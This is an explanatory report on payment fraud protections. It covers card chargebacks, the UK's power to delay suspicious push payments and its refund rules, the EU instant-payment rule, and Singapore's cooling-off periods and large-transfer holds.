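Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019 (Visa, 2026). Card payments grew even faster, from about 138 billion in fiscal 2019 to 258 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Visa's annual reports. This implies that disputes fell from roughly one in 1,800 payments to one in 2,400. The increase in disputes still means more work for banks and merchants, but it is not evidence that the typical cardholder has become more likely to dispute a payment.

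Good public figures on how often merchants win disputes are hard to find, and the best independent study is old. In 2016, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City found from payment processors' records that merchants bore the loss in roughly three-quarters of chargebacks. That figure includes the many disputes merchants never answer, so it isn't their loss rate in the cases they fight. Answering a dispute over a $30 purchase can cost more in staff time than the merchant stands to recover.

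Some cardholders dispute purchases that they made and received, which the industry calls first-party misuse or friendly fraud. It is hard to count because an honest mistake can look the same to the bank. For example, a parent may not know that a child bought something in a game, or a customer may not recognize the company name on her statement. Many estimates come from companies that sell dispute services to merchants and benefit if the problem looks large. Visa has a similar interest. When it announced six dispute products, it blamed "fraudulent disputes and administrative inefficiencies" for billions of dollars in avoidable costs but did not say how much of that came from false claims.

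The networks have made false claims easier to contest. Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0 program lets a merchant answer a fraud claim with evidence that the cardholder took part in the purchase. In October 2025, Visa began automatically checking whether US payments that pass through its online authentication service qualify for the program, and in April 2026 it introduced a fee for qualifying payments. Merchants can also send such evidence to the bank before a formal dispute begins. Mastercard gives the merchant and cardholder 72 hours to settle a complaint before the chargeback goes ahead, according to ServiceNow's *Chargeback in Mastercard transaction disputes*, a guide to dispute software for banks.

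This evidence can also count against honest victims. If a scammer takes remote control of a woman's laptop and shops with her saved card, the purchase comes from her usual device and internet address. In the merchant's records, she may then appear to have made it herself.

Card networks are also putting pressure on businesses that generate many disputes. Visa now combines reported fraud and disputes into a single ratio for online and phone sales. In April 2026, it cut the limit on that ratio for merchants in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2.2% to 1.5%, according to SeamlessChex, a payment company. The limit applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes a month, so a small shop with a high ratio may be exempt. ChargebackHelp's *Mastercard Global Merchant Audit Program Explained* reports that Mastercard will start a program in April 2027 that also combines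 fraud and other chargebacks.

Visa also gives American banks a reason to screen their customers' claims. A bank whose dispute rate exceeds 150% of the regional average pays $5 for each dispute above that threshold, according to Chargebacks911's *Visa Chargeback Rules*. The fee may discourage careless filing, but it also gives banks a small reason to reject valid complaints about cheap purchases.

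### Whether chargebacks make holds unnecessary

A hold is largely pointless when the payment can be reversed later, the merchant is solvent, and the rules give the customer a ground for dispute. Suppose the furniture shop is still trading when the woman complains about her missing $800 table. Her bank can recover the money in May or June, so a hold in March would have gained little, and it would have delayed the money from every honest sale.

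Reversal works less well when the merchant is a thief. Suppose someone opens a fake online shop and sells $5,000 of nonexistent game consoles a day for ten days, without giving a delivery date. If the acquirer pays him for each day's sales the next day, he has $50,000 by day 11. Because of Visa's 15-day wait, the first dispute over an undelivered console cannot arrive until day 16. The buyers can still get their money back, but the acquirer has to pay them while the thief keeps the $50,000.

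A seven-day payout delay would not help much, because the acquirer would have paid out $45,000 by day 16. With a 30-day delay, it would still have the full $50,000 when the first disputes arrived. Chargebacks therefore often depend on the acquirer holding the merchant's money. A 30-day delay would be very expensive for honest shops, so acquirers have reason to reserve long delays for new merchants and those that look risky.

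The rules also leave out many people who were deceived into paying. Visa's misrepresentation rule covers some scams, such as an investment company that won't let a cardholder withdraw her balance, or a company that promises to recover money she has lost and then does nothing. But her bank generally has to file the dispute within 120 days of the payment or the date she received the service, and never more than 540 days after the payment. Investment-scam victims who discover the fraud only years later miss these deadlines.

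Scammers can also route the payment through an honest merchant. For example, a scammer might persuade a victim to buy cryptocurrency with her card from a real exchange and have it sent to a wallet he controls. Under Visa rules that took effect in October 2024, she cannot claim that the cryptocurrency never arrived if the exchange sent it to the wallet address she supplied, even if she can no longer access it.

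Bank transfers offer even less protection, because the recipient may not be a merchant with an acquirer. In the United States, the victim's rights depend on who made the transfer. If a caller tricks her into revealing her password and uses it to send himself $2,000, Regulation E treats the transfer as unauthorized, and her bank generally has to refund the money, minus any amount she is liable for. If he persuades her to send the $2,000 herself, Regulation E gives her no right to a refund.

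## The United Kingdom's power to delay suspicious transfers

Before October 2024, British law gave no general right to a refund to victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster persuades someone to send a bank transfer. Many large banks had joined a voluntary refund code, but customers of other banks got little back. The law also required banks to carry out customers' orders quickly, even when they suspected a scam. Banks have had to refund eligible victims of domestic APP fraud since October 7, 2024, and since October 30 they have been able to delay a suspicious transfer until the fourth business day after the order.

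### The duty to pay

In 2018, a fraudster deceived Fiona Philipp and her husband into moving £700,000 out of her Barclays account. He claimed to work for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms. The couple went to a branch twice and ordered transfers to accounts in the United Arab Emirates that they believed were safe. Before each transfer, the bank phoned Mrs Philipp, and she confirmed she wanted to go ahead. Attempts to recall the money failed.

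Philipp sued Barclays, arguing that it should not have followed her instructions if it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was defrauding her. A five-judge panel of the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023). If a customer has money in her account and gives a clear instruction to pay, the bank must carry it out promptly. Refusing breaches the bank's duty unless the contract says otherwise.

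Mrs Philipp had relied on earlier cases about agents, such as a director who makes payments for a company. A bank must query a payment if it has good reason to think that the agent is stealing from the customer. The court explained that an agent has no authority to defraud the person he acts for, so the customer has not authorized the payment. Mrs Philipp had given the orders herself, so there was no doubt about her authority.

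The court left regulators and Parliament to decide whether victims should bear these losses. It let Mrs Philipp continue a separate claim that Barclays had been too slow to try to recall the money. It also noted that a bank could agree in its contract not to make payments it believes result from a scam.

*The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017) also require the payer's bank to get the money to the recipient's bank by the end of the business day after it receives the order. Most transfers take seconds, so a bank could already stop one and investigate for about a day, but then it had to pay or refuse. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) explains that banks needed more time because a day was often too short to investigate a complicated investment or romance scam and "break the spell" of the fraudster.

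### What the 2024 Regulations allow

The new power comes from HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*. It covers authorized push payments in sterling within the United Kingdom, but not card payments, direct debits or transfers abroad. A bank could not use it today to delay payments like Mrs Philipp's, which went abroad, and the refund rules would not cover them either.

The payer's bank may delay a payment if it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" that the order results from fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It must establish those grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the order. It may use the delay only to contact the payer, or someone else who can help it decide whether to pay, such as the police or the recipient's bank. The delay can last only as long as those inquiries require, and it must end by the close of the fourth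 business day after the order.

The bank must tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it, and anything she needs to do or provide. It must do this as soon as possible, and no later than the end of the next business day after the order. It can leave out information that would be illegal to give her, for example because it would tip off a suspect. The bank must also cover any charges or interest she owes because of the delay, even if it never makes the payment.

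HM Treasury describes the extension as up to 72 hours, while the Regulations refer to the fourth business day. The descriptions match if the 72 hours start when the ordinary deadline expires, at the end of the first business day, and if they count business days only. The Regulations are the binding text, so a weekend makes the wait longer. For a bank whose business days are Monday to Friday, the deadlines are:

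| | Order received Monday | Order received Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline to pay, and last chance to establish suspicion and notify the payer | End of Tuesday | End of Friday |
| Latest end of the delay | End of Friday | End of the following Wednesday |
| Extra time after the ordinary deadline | 72 hours | 120 hours |

Suppose a retired teacher orders a £20,000 transfer to an investment company at 9 a.m. on a Monday. Her bank's software flags the payment because she has never paid the company before and has just emptied her savings account. That afternoon, an employee discovers that the company is using the name of a real firm but a different phone number and bank account. The bank now has grounds for suspicion. It must notify her by the end of Tuesday, and it can use the rest of the week to talk to her and contact the real firm.

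If the bank establishes on Wednesday that the payment is genuine, it must send the money then. If the bank still suspects fraud on Friday, it must decide whether to pay or refuse. If nobody had found grounds for suspicion until Wednesday, the bank could not have used the power, because the deadline for establishing them would have passed.

### How the FCA expects banks to use the power

The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), published three weeks after the power took effect, explains what counts as reasonable grounds. A bank needs an objective factual basis that goes beyond speculation, but it does not need to know that a fraud has occurred. An unusual payment is only a reason to look further, since even people with regular habits sometimes make unusual payments. In the teacher's case, the empty savings account justified a check, and the false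 phone number and account details justified the delay.

The draft guidance listed types of fraud and warning signs. Most firms that commented on the list wanted to change or remove it. They said it would become outdated and push banks to delay any payment that showed one of the signs. Other respondents wanted to keep it because they worried about delays to genuine payments. The FCA removed the list, which gives banks more freedom to respond to new scams but makes it harder for a customer to predict or challenge a delay.

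While the bank investigates, the money should stay in the payer's account and keep earning any interest, but she cannot spend it. The FCA expects the bank to explain its suspicion in enough detail for her to understand the risk. It also says the bank will probably need someone she can speak to immediately, in a branch or by phone. That lets a customer clear up a mistaken suspicion and lets a victim hear from someone other than the fraudster.

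Talking to the customer does not always prevent the fraud. A victim who trusts the fraudster may give the bank false answers, as Mrs Philipp's husband did when he told the cashier that he had dealt with the receiving company before. If the bank refuses the payment, the victim may make it through another bank. Firms raised this problem with the FCA, which confirmed that a bank may try to dissuade the customer from making the payment by other means. The power to delay gives the bank no new grounds for refusing a payment, so its existing contract terms and the ordinary rules on refusals still apply.

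The recipient's bank might know that several other people have already reported the account. The FCA encourages the two banks to share information, within the limits of data protection law, but does not require it. Firms told the FCA that they had no shared system or legal framework for exchanging details of a delayed payment at the time the customer orders it. A four-day delay is less useful if one bank spends much of it waiting for the other to reply.

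The 2024 Regulations don't give the recipient's bank a similar power to delay payments. The bank must normally make incoming money available immediately. In the FCA's view, it is not liable for a delay if releasing the money would break laws against money laundering or terrorist financing, or if circumstances outside its control prevent it from finding out whether doing so would break those laws.

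### Refunds and the incentive to investigate

Banks can choose whether to use the power, and the refund rules give them a financial reason to do so. Under the voluntary code, member banks refunded 68% of their customers' APP losses in 2023, compared with 17% at other firms, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026). The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned that study of its own rules, which now apply to both groups.

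The victim's bank must normally refund her within five business days, and the bank that received the money pays half of the refund. The rules protect individuals, very small businesses and charities who pay by Faster Payments or CHAPS, the British system for large same-day transfers. They exclude international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and ordinary disputes about the quality of goods or services. They also generally exclude transfers between a person's own accounts.

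The compulsory refund is limited to £85,000 per claim. The PSR first proposed £415,000 but lowered the figure after the industry objected, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*. The victim's bank can deduct an excess of up to £100 from each claim.

Customers must also pay attention to relevant warnings, report a suspected scam promptly, answer the bank's questions, and agree to a police report if the bank requires one. A bank can refuse a refund if the customer has not been careful enough. Neither this exception nor the excess applies to vulnerable customers whose circumstances seriously affected their ability to protect themselves.

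Under the refund rules, delaying a suspicious transfer can save a bank money only because the bank would otherwise have to contribute to a refund. If the teacher's £20,000 transfer turned out to be a scam, each bank would pay £10,000, ignoring the excess. Suppose that 5% of similar flagged payments are fraudulent and that a delay leads to the cancellation of half of those. Each delay then saves her bank an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × £10,000, or £250, and saves the recipient's bank the same amount.

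For a fraudulent payment of £950, about the average for Faster Payments in 2025, her bank would save less than £12 by the same calculation. A few phone calls could cost more than that, so banks have reason to focus on large payments. But their savings stop growing at the cap. If a customer loses £200,000, the two banks together owe her at most £85,000, and she bears at least £115,000 unless they choose to pay more. Such cases are rare. Frontier Economics found that the cap covers more than 99% of reimbursable claims and more than 95% of their value.

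The customer's duty of caution may give the bank a second reason to delay. If the bank tells her exactly why it suspects a payment and she insists on going ahead, it can more easily argue that she was careless. Banks have seldom used this exception.

### What has happened since

Between October 7, 2024, and March 31, 2026, victims made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 qualified for a refund, according to the PSR (2026). Banks returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in the qualifying claims. They closed 82% of claims within five business days and rejected 3% because the customer had not taken enough care.

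The 88% figure excludes claims that fall outside the rules. Frontier Economics used a broader measure of APP losses and found that the share refunded rose from 54% before the rules to 65% afterwards. The PSR also cites a UK Finance figure of 61% for personal accounts in 2024, but that figure covers a different set of cases and may include international payments. On Frontier's measure, the share refunded ranged from 21% to 94% across firms, partly because firms recorded their cases differently.

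It is harder to establish whether APP fraud has fallen. Frontier estimates that the monthly value of scams over Faster Payments was about 21% lower in the first year of mandatory refunds than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from around 40,000 a month to 35,000, though it rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly because of smaller scams. UK Finance's annual report, by contrast, shows that APP claims increased in 2025.

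Much of the disagreement comes from how the two organizations date a fraud. If a man pays into a fake investment fund in June 2023 and his bank closes his claim in May 2025, Frontier counts the loss in 2023 and UK Finance counts it in 2025. UK Finance's total for 2025 therefore includes many scams that took place before the refund rules. Frontier collected its data in December 2025, so its count omits a scam payment from June 2025 if the victim had not yet discovered it.

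On the day the study came out, UK Finance (2026) objected that data based on transaction dates alone give an incomplete picture, particularly for investment and romance fraud. Frontier accepts that it cannot yet measure the effect on long-running scams, which are the cases where a bank most needs extra time.

The cause of the fall is uncertain too. The refund rules applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no unaffected group for comparison. It found the largest reductions at the firms that had the highest fraud rates before the change, as one would expect if the rules affected those firms most, but firms with unusually bad figures often improve anyway. The power to delay payments began only 23 days after mandatory refunds, so the delays' contribution cannot be determined from the 21% fall.

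Some fraud may have moved to international payments. International APP scams increased, and neither the refund rules nor the power to delay covers them. Frontier estimates that the PSR's policies bring a benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year after subtracting the extra costs to banks. This excludes two less certain effects, a further £18 million reduction in scams that victims have not yet reported and a £39 million increase in international scams. If the policies caused both, the result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier still thinks the policies probably did more good than harm, because APP fraud would likely have grown without them. The PSR plans a formal consultation on the rules in December 2026, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

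Figures on how banks use the power to delay are much harder to find. The PSR's public data cover claims and refunds, not how many payments banks delayed or how many of the delayed payments were genuine. The FCA tells banks to record the grounds for each delay, its length, the amount, and whether the payment went ahead. It planned to collect some of this information through its normal supervision and to consult later on permanent reporting, although some respondents had asked for mandatory monitoring from the start.

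The Treasury expected between 0.04% and 0.24% of payments to raise a fraud alert, with a best estimate of about 0.12%, or one in 830. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks official estimates of what new rules cost businesses, reviewed this forecast in *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). Confirmed APP fraud accounted for about one in 11,400 Faster Payments in 2025. As a rough estimate, alerts would therefore outnumber confirmed frauds by about 14 to one, so at least 13 of every 14 alerts would concern a genuine payment or a fraud that nobody confirmed.

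Banks would delay far fewer payments than trigger alerts, since staff can clear many alerts quickly and an alert alone may not be reasonable grounds for suspicion. The Treasury expected the power to affect only a very small percentage of payments.

### What a delay costs a genuine payer

The forecast benefits of the power were £87.7 million. Banks' savings on refunds made up £86.3 million of this, and the rest was excesses that customers would no longer pay. The RPC noted that the Treasury had added a discussion of the risk to genuine payments, but the total includes no estimate of that risk's cost. The Treasury also compared the new power only with doing nothing, so it did not test whether one extra day would achieve most of the benefit of three. The RPC rated the Treasury's monitoring plans as weak.

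A hold can make a home buyer miss her completion date. Suppose she is due to complete on a Friday and orders a £60,000 transfer to her solicitor on the Wednesday before. Her bank finds grounds for suspicion on Thursday and may then hold the money until the end of the next Tuesday. If the sale completes on the Wednesday after that, five days late, and she owes the seller £80 for each day under her contract, her bank must cover the £400.

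The bank would probably not have to pay for her hotel or for a second booking of the removal van. The FCA says the liability covers only interest and charges that result directly from the delay. The bank is also liable only to its own customer, so if the seller misses his own purchase because her money is late, the Regulations give him no claim against her bank.

But a house purchase is also an obvious target for malicious redirection, and her bank can often rule that out with one call to the solicitor. If the solicitor confirms the details on Thursday morning, the bank must release the money then, and the sale can still go through on Friday. So the harm to a genuine buyer depends more on how quickly the bank calls than on the four-day limit.

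A delay can cost an investor money even if nobody charges them for paying late. In 2026, a New Zealand ombudsman considered a case about a delayed $500,000 purchase of gold. If the price of gold rose by 2% while a bank held such a payment, the buyer would need another $10,000 to buy the same amount. In Britain, the Regulations would not make the bank pay that difference. Several firms had asked whether they would be liable for missed investment gains, and the Treasury decided that they would not be. Wider liability would protect genuine investors better, but it would make banks more reluctant to delay payments into investment scams.

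Delays also cause trouble for shops that accept open banking payments, in which an app or website sends the order to the customer's bank. The customer may believe she has paid while the shop has received no money. The shop may then cancel the sale, and the payment may arrive days later. Some firms asked the FCA to exempt these payments, but it had no power to do so in guidance. It told banks to treat them like any other transfer unless they have objective evidence for treating them differently, but did not require banks to notify the app of a delay.

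Larger businesses can opt out of the power if their bank agrees. A big law firm that sends completion money for its clients could arrange for the ordinary next-day deadline to apply to all its transfers. Consumers, charities and the smallest businesses cannot opt out. The Treasury thought very small firms would lack the bargaining power to negotiate such terms and could also be victims of APP fraud.

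Frontier Economics found that stronger fraud controls appear to have made some payments more difficult, but it found limited evidence of serious wider harm to consumers or businesses. The finding covers all the controls banks tightened, including warnings and refusals, so it does not isolate the effect of delays. Frontier could not quantify the harm from the added difficulty.

### The European Union's ten-second rule

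A British bank can delay a Faster Payment because the legal deadline is the next business day, although the system usually delivers the money sooner. In the European Union, by contrast, a 2024 regulation requires instant payments to reach the recipient within ten seconds, at any hour. Banks in the euro area have had to be able to receive these payments since January 2025 and to send them since October 2025. They must also check whether the recipient's name matches the account before the customer approves the payment.

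Software can assess a payment in ten seconds, but bank staff can't phone the customer in that time. Under that rule alone, a bank with doubts about an instant transfer must either allow or reject it. If it rejects the teacher's £20,000 payment, the money is safe for the moment, but she may try again elsewhere before anyone has spoken to her.

The European Union's new Payment Services Regulation includes rules on blocking payments that banks suspect are fraudulent. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025. Banks will have a transition period after it is formally adopted before they have to comply.

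## Cooling-off periods and automatic holds in Singapore

A British bank needs grounds for suspicion before it can delay a transfer, but banks in Singapore also impose delays automatically after certain events. When a customer sets up banking on a new phone, the bank blocks some account changes for at least 12 hours. Since October 15, 2025, seven major banks have also held or rejected most online payments from a large account once more than half its balance has left within a day.

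Under these rules, the bank does not have to judge whether someone has deceived the customer. Both customers and fraudsters can learn the rules in advance and plan around them. The rules also delay honest people who replace a phone or move their savings.

### Twelve hours after a new phone

In December 2021, customers of OCBC, one of Singapore's three local banks, received text messages that seemed to come from the bank. Many appeared in the same thread as genuine ones. Their links led to a copy of the bank's website, where customers typed their login details and one-time passcodes. Thieves used these to take over the accounts, and 790 customers lost S$13.7 million, an average of about S$17,300 each. Singapore's finance minister gave this account to Parliament in a statement reproduced in Finextra's *MAS to lay down further measures to strengthen response to phishing scams*.

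Thieves can do the most harm by activating a victim's digital token on their own phones. The token is the software in a banking app that approves logins and payments, so a thief who has it no longer needs to ask the victim for codes. In January 2022, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which is the central bank and financial regulator, announced with the banks' trade association that banks would wait at least 12 hours before activating a new token.

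The current rule took effect on December 16, 2024. It starts the 12 hours when the token becomes active and restricts only "high-risk activities." OCBC's *E-payments user protection guidelines*, a summary of MAS's guidelines for customers, lists four:

- adding a payee
- raising the limit on outgoing payments
- turning off payment alerts
- changing the customer's phone number, email or postal address

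The bank therefore blocks customers from adding payees during the 12 hours, but adding a payee does not itself start a 12-hour wait. If a customer adds a payee on a phone she has used for years, the guidelines require the bank to warn her of the risks, obtain an extra confirmation and send her an alert, but not to make her wait.

Some firms also start the cooling-off period when a customer logs in on a new device. These include DBS, according to its guide *About Shared Responsibility Framework (SRF)*, and e-wallets such as Grab, according to The Star's *Financial institutions, telcos in Singapore to be accountable to scam victims* (2024).

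Suppose a woman with S$30,000 in her account types her details into a fake banking site at 10 p.m., and the thief activates a token on his phone ten minutes later. Her bank sends an alert to the contact details it already has. Until at least 10:10 the next morning, the thief cannot add a mule's account as a payee or raise her transfer limit. He also cannot turn off her alerts or change her phone number, so the warning still reaches her. If she reads it before the wait ends, she can call the bank or use its kill switch, which freezes her accounts immediately. Without the wait, he could have sent the money to the mule that night.

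This delay causes customers little inconvenience. A customer who replaces her phone every three years faces it about that often, and she can still pay people already on her payee list. The delay also works well against account takeovers, because a single alert can expose them.

A thief can wait out the 12 hours, so the delay fails if the victim misses the alert or cannot act on it. During the 2021 scam, OCBC's call center was overwhelmed and some victims struggled to report the fraud. A kill switch that customers can operate themselves reduces that problem.

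Thieves can also avoid triggering the 12-hour wait by not activating a new token. In some phishing cases, they obtain the victim's login details and then persuade her to approve the fraudulent payments in her own banking app, according to Deputy Prime Minister and MAS chairman Gan Kim Yong in *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026).

### Who pays when a bank skips a step

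The cooling-off period is one of banks' duties under the Shared Responsibility Framework, which MAS and the telecoms regulator introduced in December 2024. The framework assigns losses from certain phishing scams in a fixed order. A bank that failed in any of its duties bears the full loss. If the bank met them all, the investigation turns to the phone company, which must block known phishing links and accept bulk text messages only from authorized senders. A phone company that failed to do so bears the full loss, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Financial institutions, telcos to be accountable to scam victims*. If both companies met their duties, the framework gives the victim no right to a payout.

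The Shared Responsibility Framework covers victims who reveal their login details on a fake website or app that imitates a real business or government body. According to Reed Smith's *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams*, it excludes malware, non-digital phishing, and payments the victim authorized. A man who sends his savings to a fake investment fund therefore has no claim under the framework, whereas the British rules would usually entitle him to a refund up to their limit.

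The two systems give banks different incentives. A British bank saves money when it stops a fraud, whatever method it uses. A bank in Singapore avoids liability under the framework by performing the listed duties, even if the thief succeeds, so it has good reason to prefer a fixed test that it can later prove it applied.

After a public consultation, MAS added a requirement for banks to watch for phishing thefts that rapidly drain an account. A bank that detects such a theft must either block the payment until the customer confirms it, or notify the customer and hold the payment for at least 24 hours, as Singapore Law Watch's *Banks to have real-time fraud detection from mid-2025* (2024) reports. Banks had an extra six months to prepare, until June 16, 2025.

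### Half the balance in a day

The seven banks (DBS, OCBC, UOB, Citibank, HSBC, Maybank and Standard Chartered) adopted a common safeguard four months later. According to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025), it covers personal current and savings accounts with at least S$50,000. If a payment would bring total withdrawals over 24 hours to more than half the balance, the bank holds or rejects that payment and every later one, apart from exempt payments.

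Suppose a customer has S$80,000 in her account on Monday morning:

| Time on Monday | Payment | Total in 24 hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 a.m. | S$25,000 to a car dealer | S$25,000 (31%) | Goes through |
| 2 p.m. | S$20,000 to an investment firm | S$45,000 (56%) | Held until 2 p.m. Tuesday, or rejected |
| 3 p.m. | S$100 to a friend | S$45,100 (56%) | Held until 3 p.m. Tuesday, or rejected |
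| 4 p.m. | Electricity bill, to a company the bank lists as a billing organization | Exempt | Goes through |

The S$100 payment is held only because the safeguard has already been triggered. Recurring standing orders, recurring direct debits (known in Singapore as GIRO payments), and cash withdrawals at branches and ATMs are also exempt.

The table compares both large payments with the S$80,000 she had at the start. The banks' announcement doesn't specify when the balance is measured, and the timing can change the result. Reed Smith describes the framework's test as a balance of at least S$50,000 immediately before the transaction. If the car had cost S$35,000, or 44% of the balance, she would have had S$45,000 left before the next payment. Read literally, that test would then let her send the rest without a hold. A bank that used her starting balance of S$80,000 would stop the second payment.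 The seven banks apply the safeguard with some variations, so customers of different banks may get different results.

The safeguard also treats each account separately. A customer with S$500,000 in one account and S$60,000 in another triggers it by sending S$31,000 from the smaller one, although that is less than 6% of her money at the bank. Someone who splits S$80,000 equally between two accounts never triggers it.

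If the customer does nothing, the bank sends a held payment after 24 hours. She can cancel it before then through the app, the website or the call center, depending on the bank. To have it sent sooner, she can verify it with the bank. She cannot approve a recipient in advance to avoid the hold. If the bank rejected the payment, she must verify it and submit it again.

The bank announces the hold on the channel the payer used, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025). This works well when the customer requested the payment. If a thief requested it from another device, the message may appear on the thief's screen, and the customer has to rely on the separate alerts sent to her registered contact details.

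### The "cognitive break"

The banks describe the 24 hours as a "cognitive break" for victims who ordered the payment themselves. Fraudsters often create panic or excitement and insist that the victim act at once. A day to think may let the victim notice a flaw in the story or mention it to a relative. Sun (2025), then a minister of state for home affairs, said in *Committee of Supply Debate 2025 on "Working Together to Fight Scams"* that cooling-off periods also give the authorities more time to detect and stop a scam. She was speaking about planned waits before customers could raise their payment limits or change their contact details.

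The framework that produced this safeguard compensates only phishing victims who did not authorize the payment, but about four-fifths of reported scams involve transfers that victims made themselves. Banks hold both kinds of payment because they often cannot tell them apart when the order arrives.

Someone who still believes in a fake investment after 24 hours would probably have confirmed the payment if the bank had asked, so releasing it automatically may weaken her protection only slightly. Automatic release matters more when a thief has taken over the account. If the real customer is ill or traveling and misses the alerts, a held payment goes to the thief the next day, whereas the money would still be in her account if the bank had required her confirmation.

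There is little public evidence on how often people change their minds. The banks credited their security measures with preventing S$78 million of losses in the first seven months of 2025, before the safeguard began. In February 2026, Gan told Parliament that a substantial number of the payments banks flag turn out to be legitimate. He did not say how many, or how many held payments customers had cancelled.

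The S$50,000 minimum matches the framework. The banks' association says that a lower minimum could cause too many false alerts and inconvenience most customers. The minimum also leaves most scams outside the safeguard, which is triggered only when someone tries to move more than S$25,000 within a day. In the first half of 2026, 69.5% of reported cases involved losses below S$5,000, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. But large cases account for much of the money lost. Investment scam victims lost S$75,267 on average.

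A published threshold is also easy to avoid. A scammer could tell a victim with S$80,000 to send 49%, or S$39,200, on Monday. The remaining S$40,800 would be below the minimum balance for the rule, so she could send all of it on Tuesday without triggering a hold under the rule. The scammer would lose only a day. The banks' other checks, whose settings are unpublished, could still catch the two payments. In his 2022 statement on the OCBC scam, the finance minister argued that publishing the exact settings of banks' fraud controls would be counterproductive. However, customers need to know the rule to plan a house purchase around it.

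### Complaints and replies

In January 2022, long before the banks adopted a delay on large transfers, an opposition member of Parliament proposed cooling-off periods for large and unusual transfers abroad. Tharman (2022) answered in *Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Question On Proposal For Default Opt-In Cooling-Off Period* that MAS was considering the idea but did not want to impair the speed and convenience that customers expect for legitimate payments.

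Customers made the same point when the safeguard was introduced. Fintech News Singapore (2025) collected many of their objections from online forums. Home buyers worried most about deadlines. A buyer often pays a fee for an option to purchase a property by a certain date, and may wait until the last day to send the much larger payment needed to exercise it. With a 24-hour hold, she could lose both the fee and the home. Investors complained that they might miss a trade or a bank's promotional interest rate.

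Banks probably don't hold payments to keep the money longer, although others suspected this. They go on paying interest during the hold. Even if a bank earns 2% a year more on the money than it pays the customer, holding S$45,000 for a day brings in about S$2.50, which would hardly cover the cost of handling one customer call.

Hannah Yee-Fen Lim, a professor at Nanyang Business School, argued that preventing a single scam would make the safeguard worthwhile. But that depends on how many honest people have to wait. Suppose the average held payment is S$45,000 and one victim in five cancels during the 24 hours. Each fraudulent payment held then saves S$9,000 on average, if none of the money could have been recovered later. If the wait costs most honest customers the equivalent of S$5, but one in 1,000 forfeits a S$15,000 option fee, the average cost is S$20 per genuine payment. The safeguard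 then breaks even if about one held payment in 450 is fraudulent.

These figures are invented, but they show how rare, expensive accidents can make up most of the cost: forfeited fees account for S$15 of the S$20. Quick release for urgent payments would remove much of that cost. The banks offer it through branches, ATMs or call centers, but a buyer who discovers the hold late at night may not be able to use all of them in time.

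One reader of The Straits Times asked the banks to exempt transfers to a customer's own account at another bank, and another complained about delays to genuine transfers. The exemption request drew the most detailed reply. In *Joint Association Of Banks In Singapore- Monetary Authority Of Singapore Response*, Ong-Ang and Chew (2025) refused it because a bank cannot confirm who owns an account elsewhere, and because scammers have moved money between a victim's own accounts before sending it on.

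A name check like the euro area's could ease the first problem by identifying many transfers between a person's own accounts. The second problem would remain, because exempting such transfers would let a thief who controls a victim's accounts at two banks move S$80,000 from the bank that would have held it to one outside the group of seven, and then on to a mule.

A member of Parliament asked about exempting these transfers and payments to government agencies, but MAS did not immediately agree. Gan replied that bills from agencies on a bank's list of billing organizations were already exempt, according to Fintech News Singapore. He advised customers to plan ahead for other large transfers. MAS and the banks say they will keep refining the safeguard.

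### What happened to losses

Reported scam losses in Singapore reached a record S$1.1 billion in 2024 but have since fallen. The police counted S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026, down 17.9% from S$500.2 million in the first half of 2025. The safeguard began in the second half of 2025.

Phishing losses fell much faster, from S$30.0 million to S$9.6 million. The number of cases fell only from 3,772 to 3,104, so the average loss dropped from about S$8,000 to S$3,100. If the average had stayed the same, the drop in cases would have reduced losses by about S$5 million. The remaining S$15 million came from smaller losses per case.

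The drop in the average loss would be expected if the safeguard were stopping thieves from emptying large accounts. Scams of all kinds with losses of at least S$100,000 also fell by 24.5%, while total scam cases fell by 14.4%. But a few unusually large phishing thefts in early 2025 could also have caused the drop in the average, and the totals are not detailed enough to tell which explanation is right.

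More than half of the overall S$89.6 million fall in losses came from cryptocurrency held in victims' own crypto accounts and wallets, where losses dropped by S$49.4 million. A bank hold can affect these losses only indirectly, by delaying a victim's transfer to buy the cryptocurrency. The police suggest that their new cryptocurrency tracing team and public education may have helped.

Scammers were also reaching fewer people. Cases that began with a phone call fell by 49.1%. In the first half of 2026, the police disrupted 47,500 mobile lines and 52,200 malicious websites linked to scams. The government had ordered Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation scams, limited each person to ten postpaid SIM cards, and introduced caning for scam offenses. Major banks had begun sending customers an in-app notice when calling them, which makes it harder to impersonate a bank. Since July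 2024, the banks had also been replacing text-message login passcodes with digital tokens. Any of these measures could have reduced phishing.

The improvement is less clear for the scams the banks designed the cognitive break to address. Investment scam cases fell 16.2%, but losses fell only 5.1%, to S$169.8 million, so the average loss rose. These figures may understate the break's effect because, as in Britain, many of the payments behind recent reports may predate the new rule. Losses from business email fraud, in which criminals typically pose as a supplier or an executive, nearly tripled to S$57.3 million. The safeguard covers only personal accounts, so it could not have stopped companies from paying.

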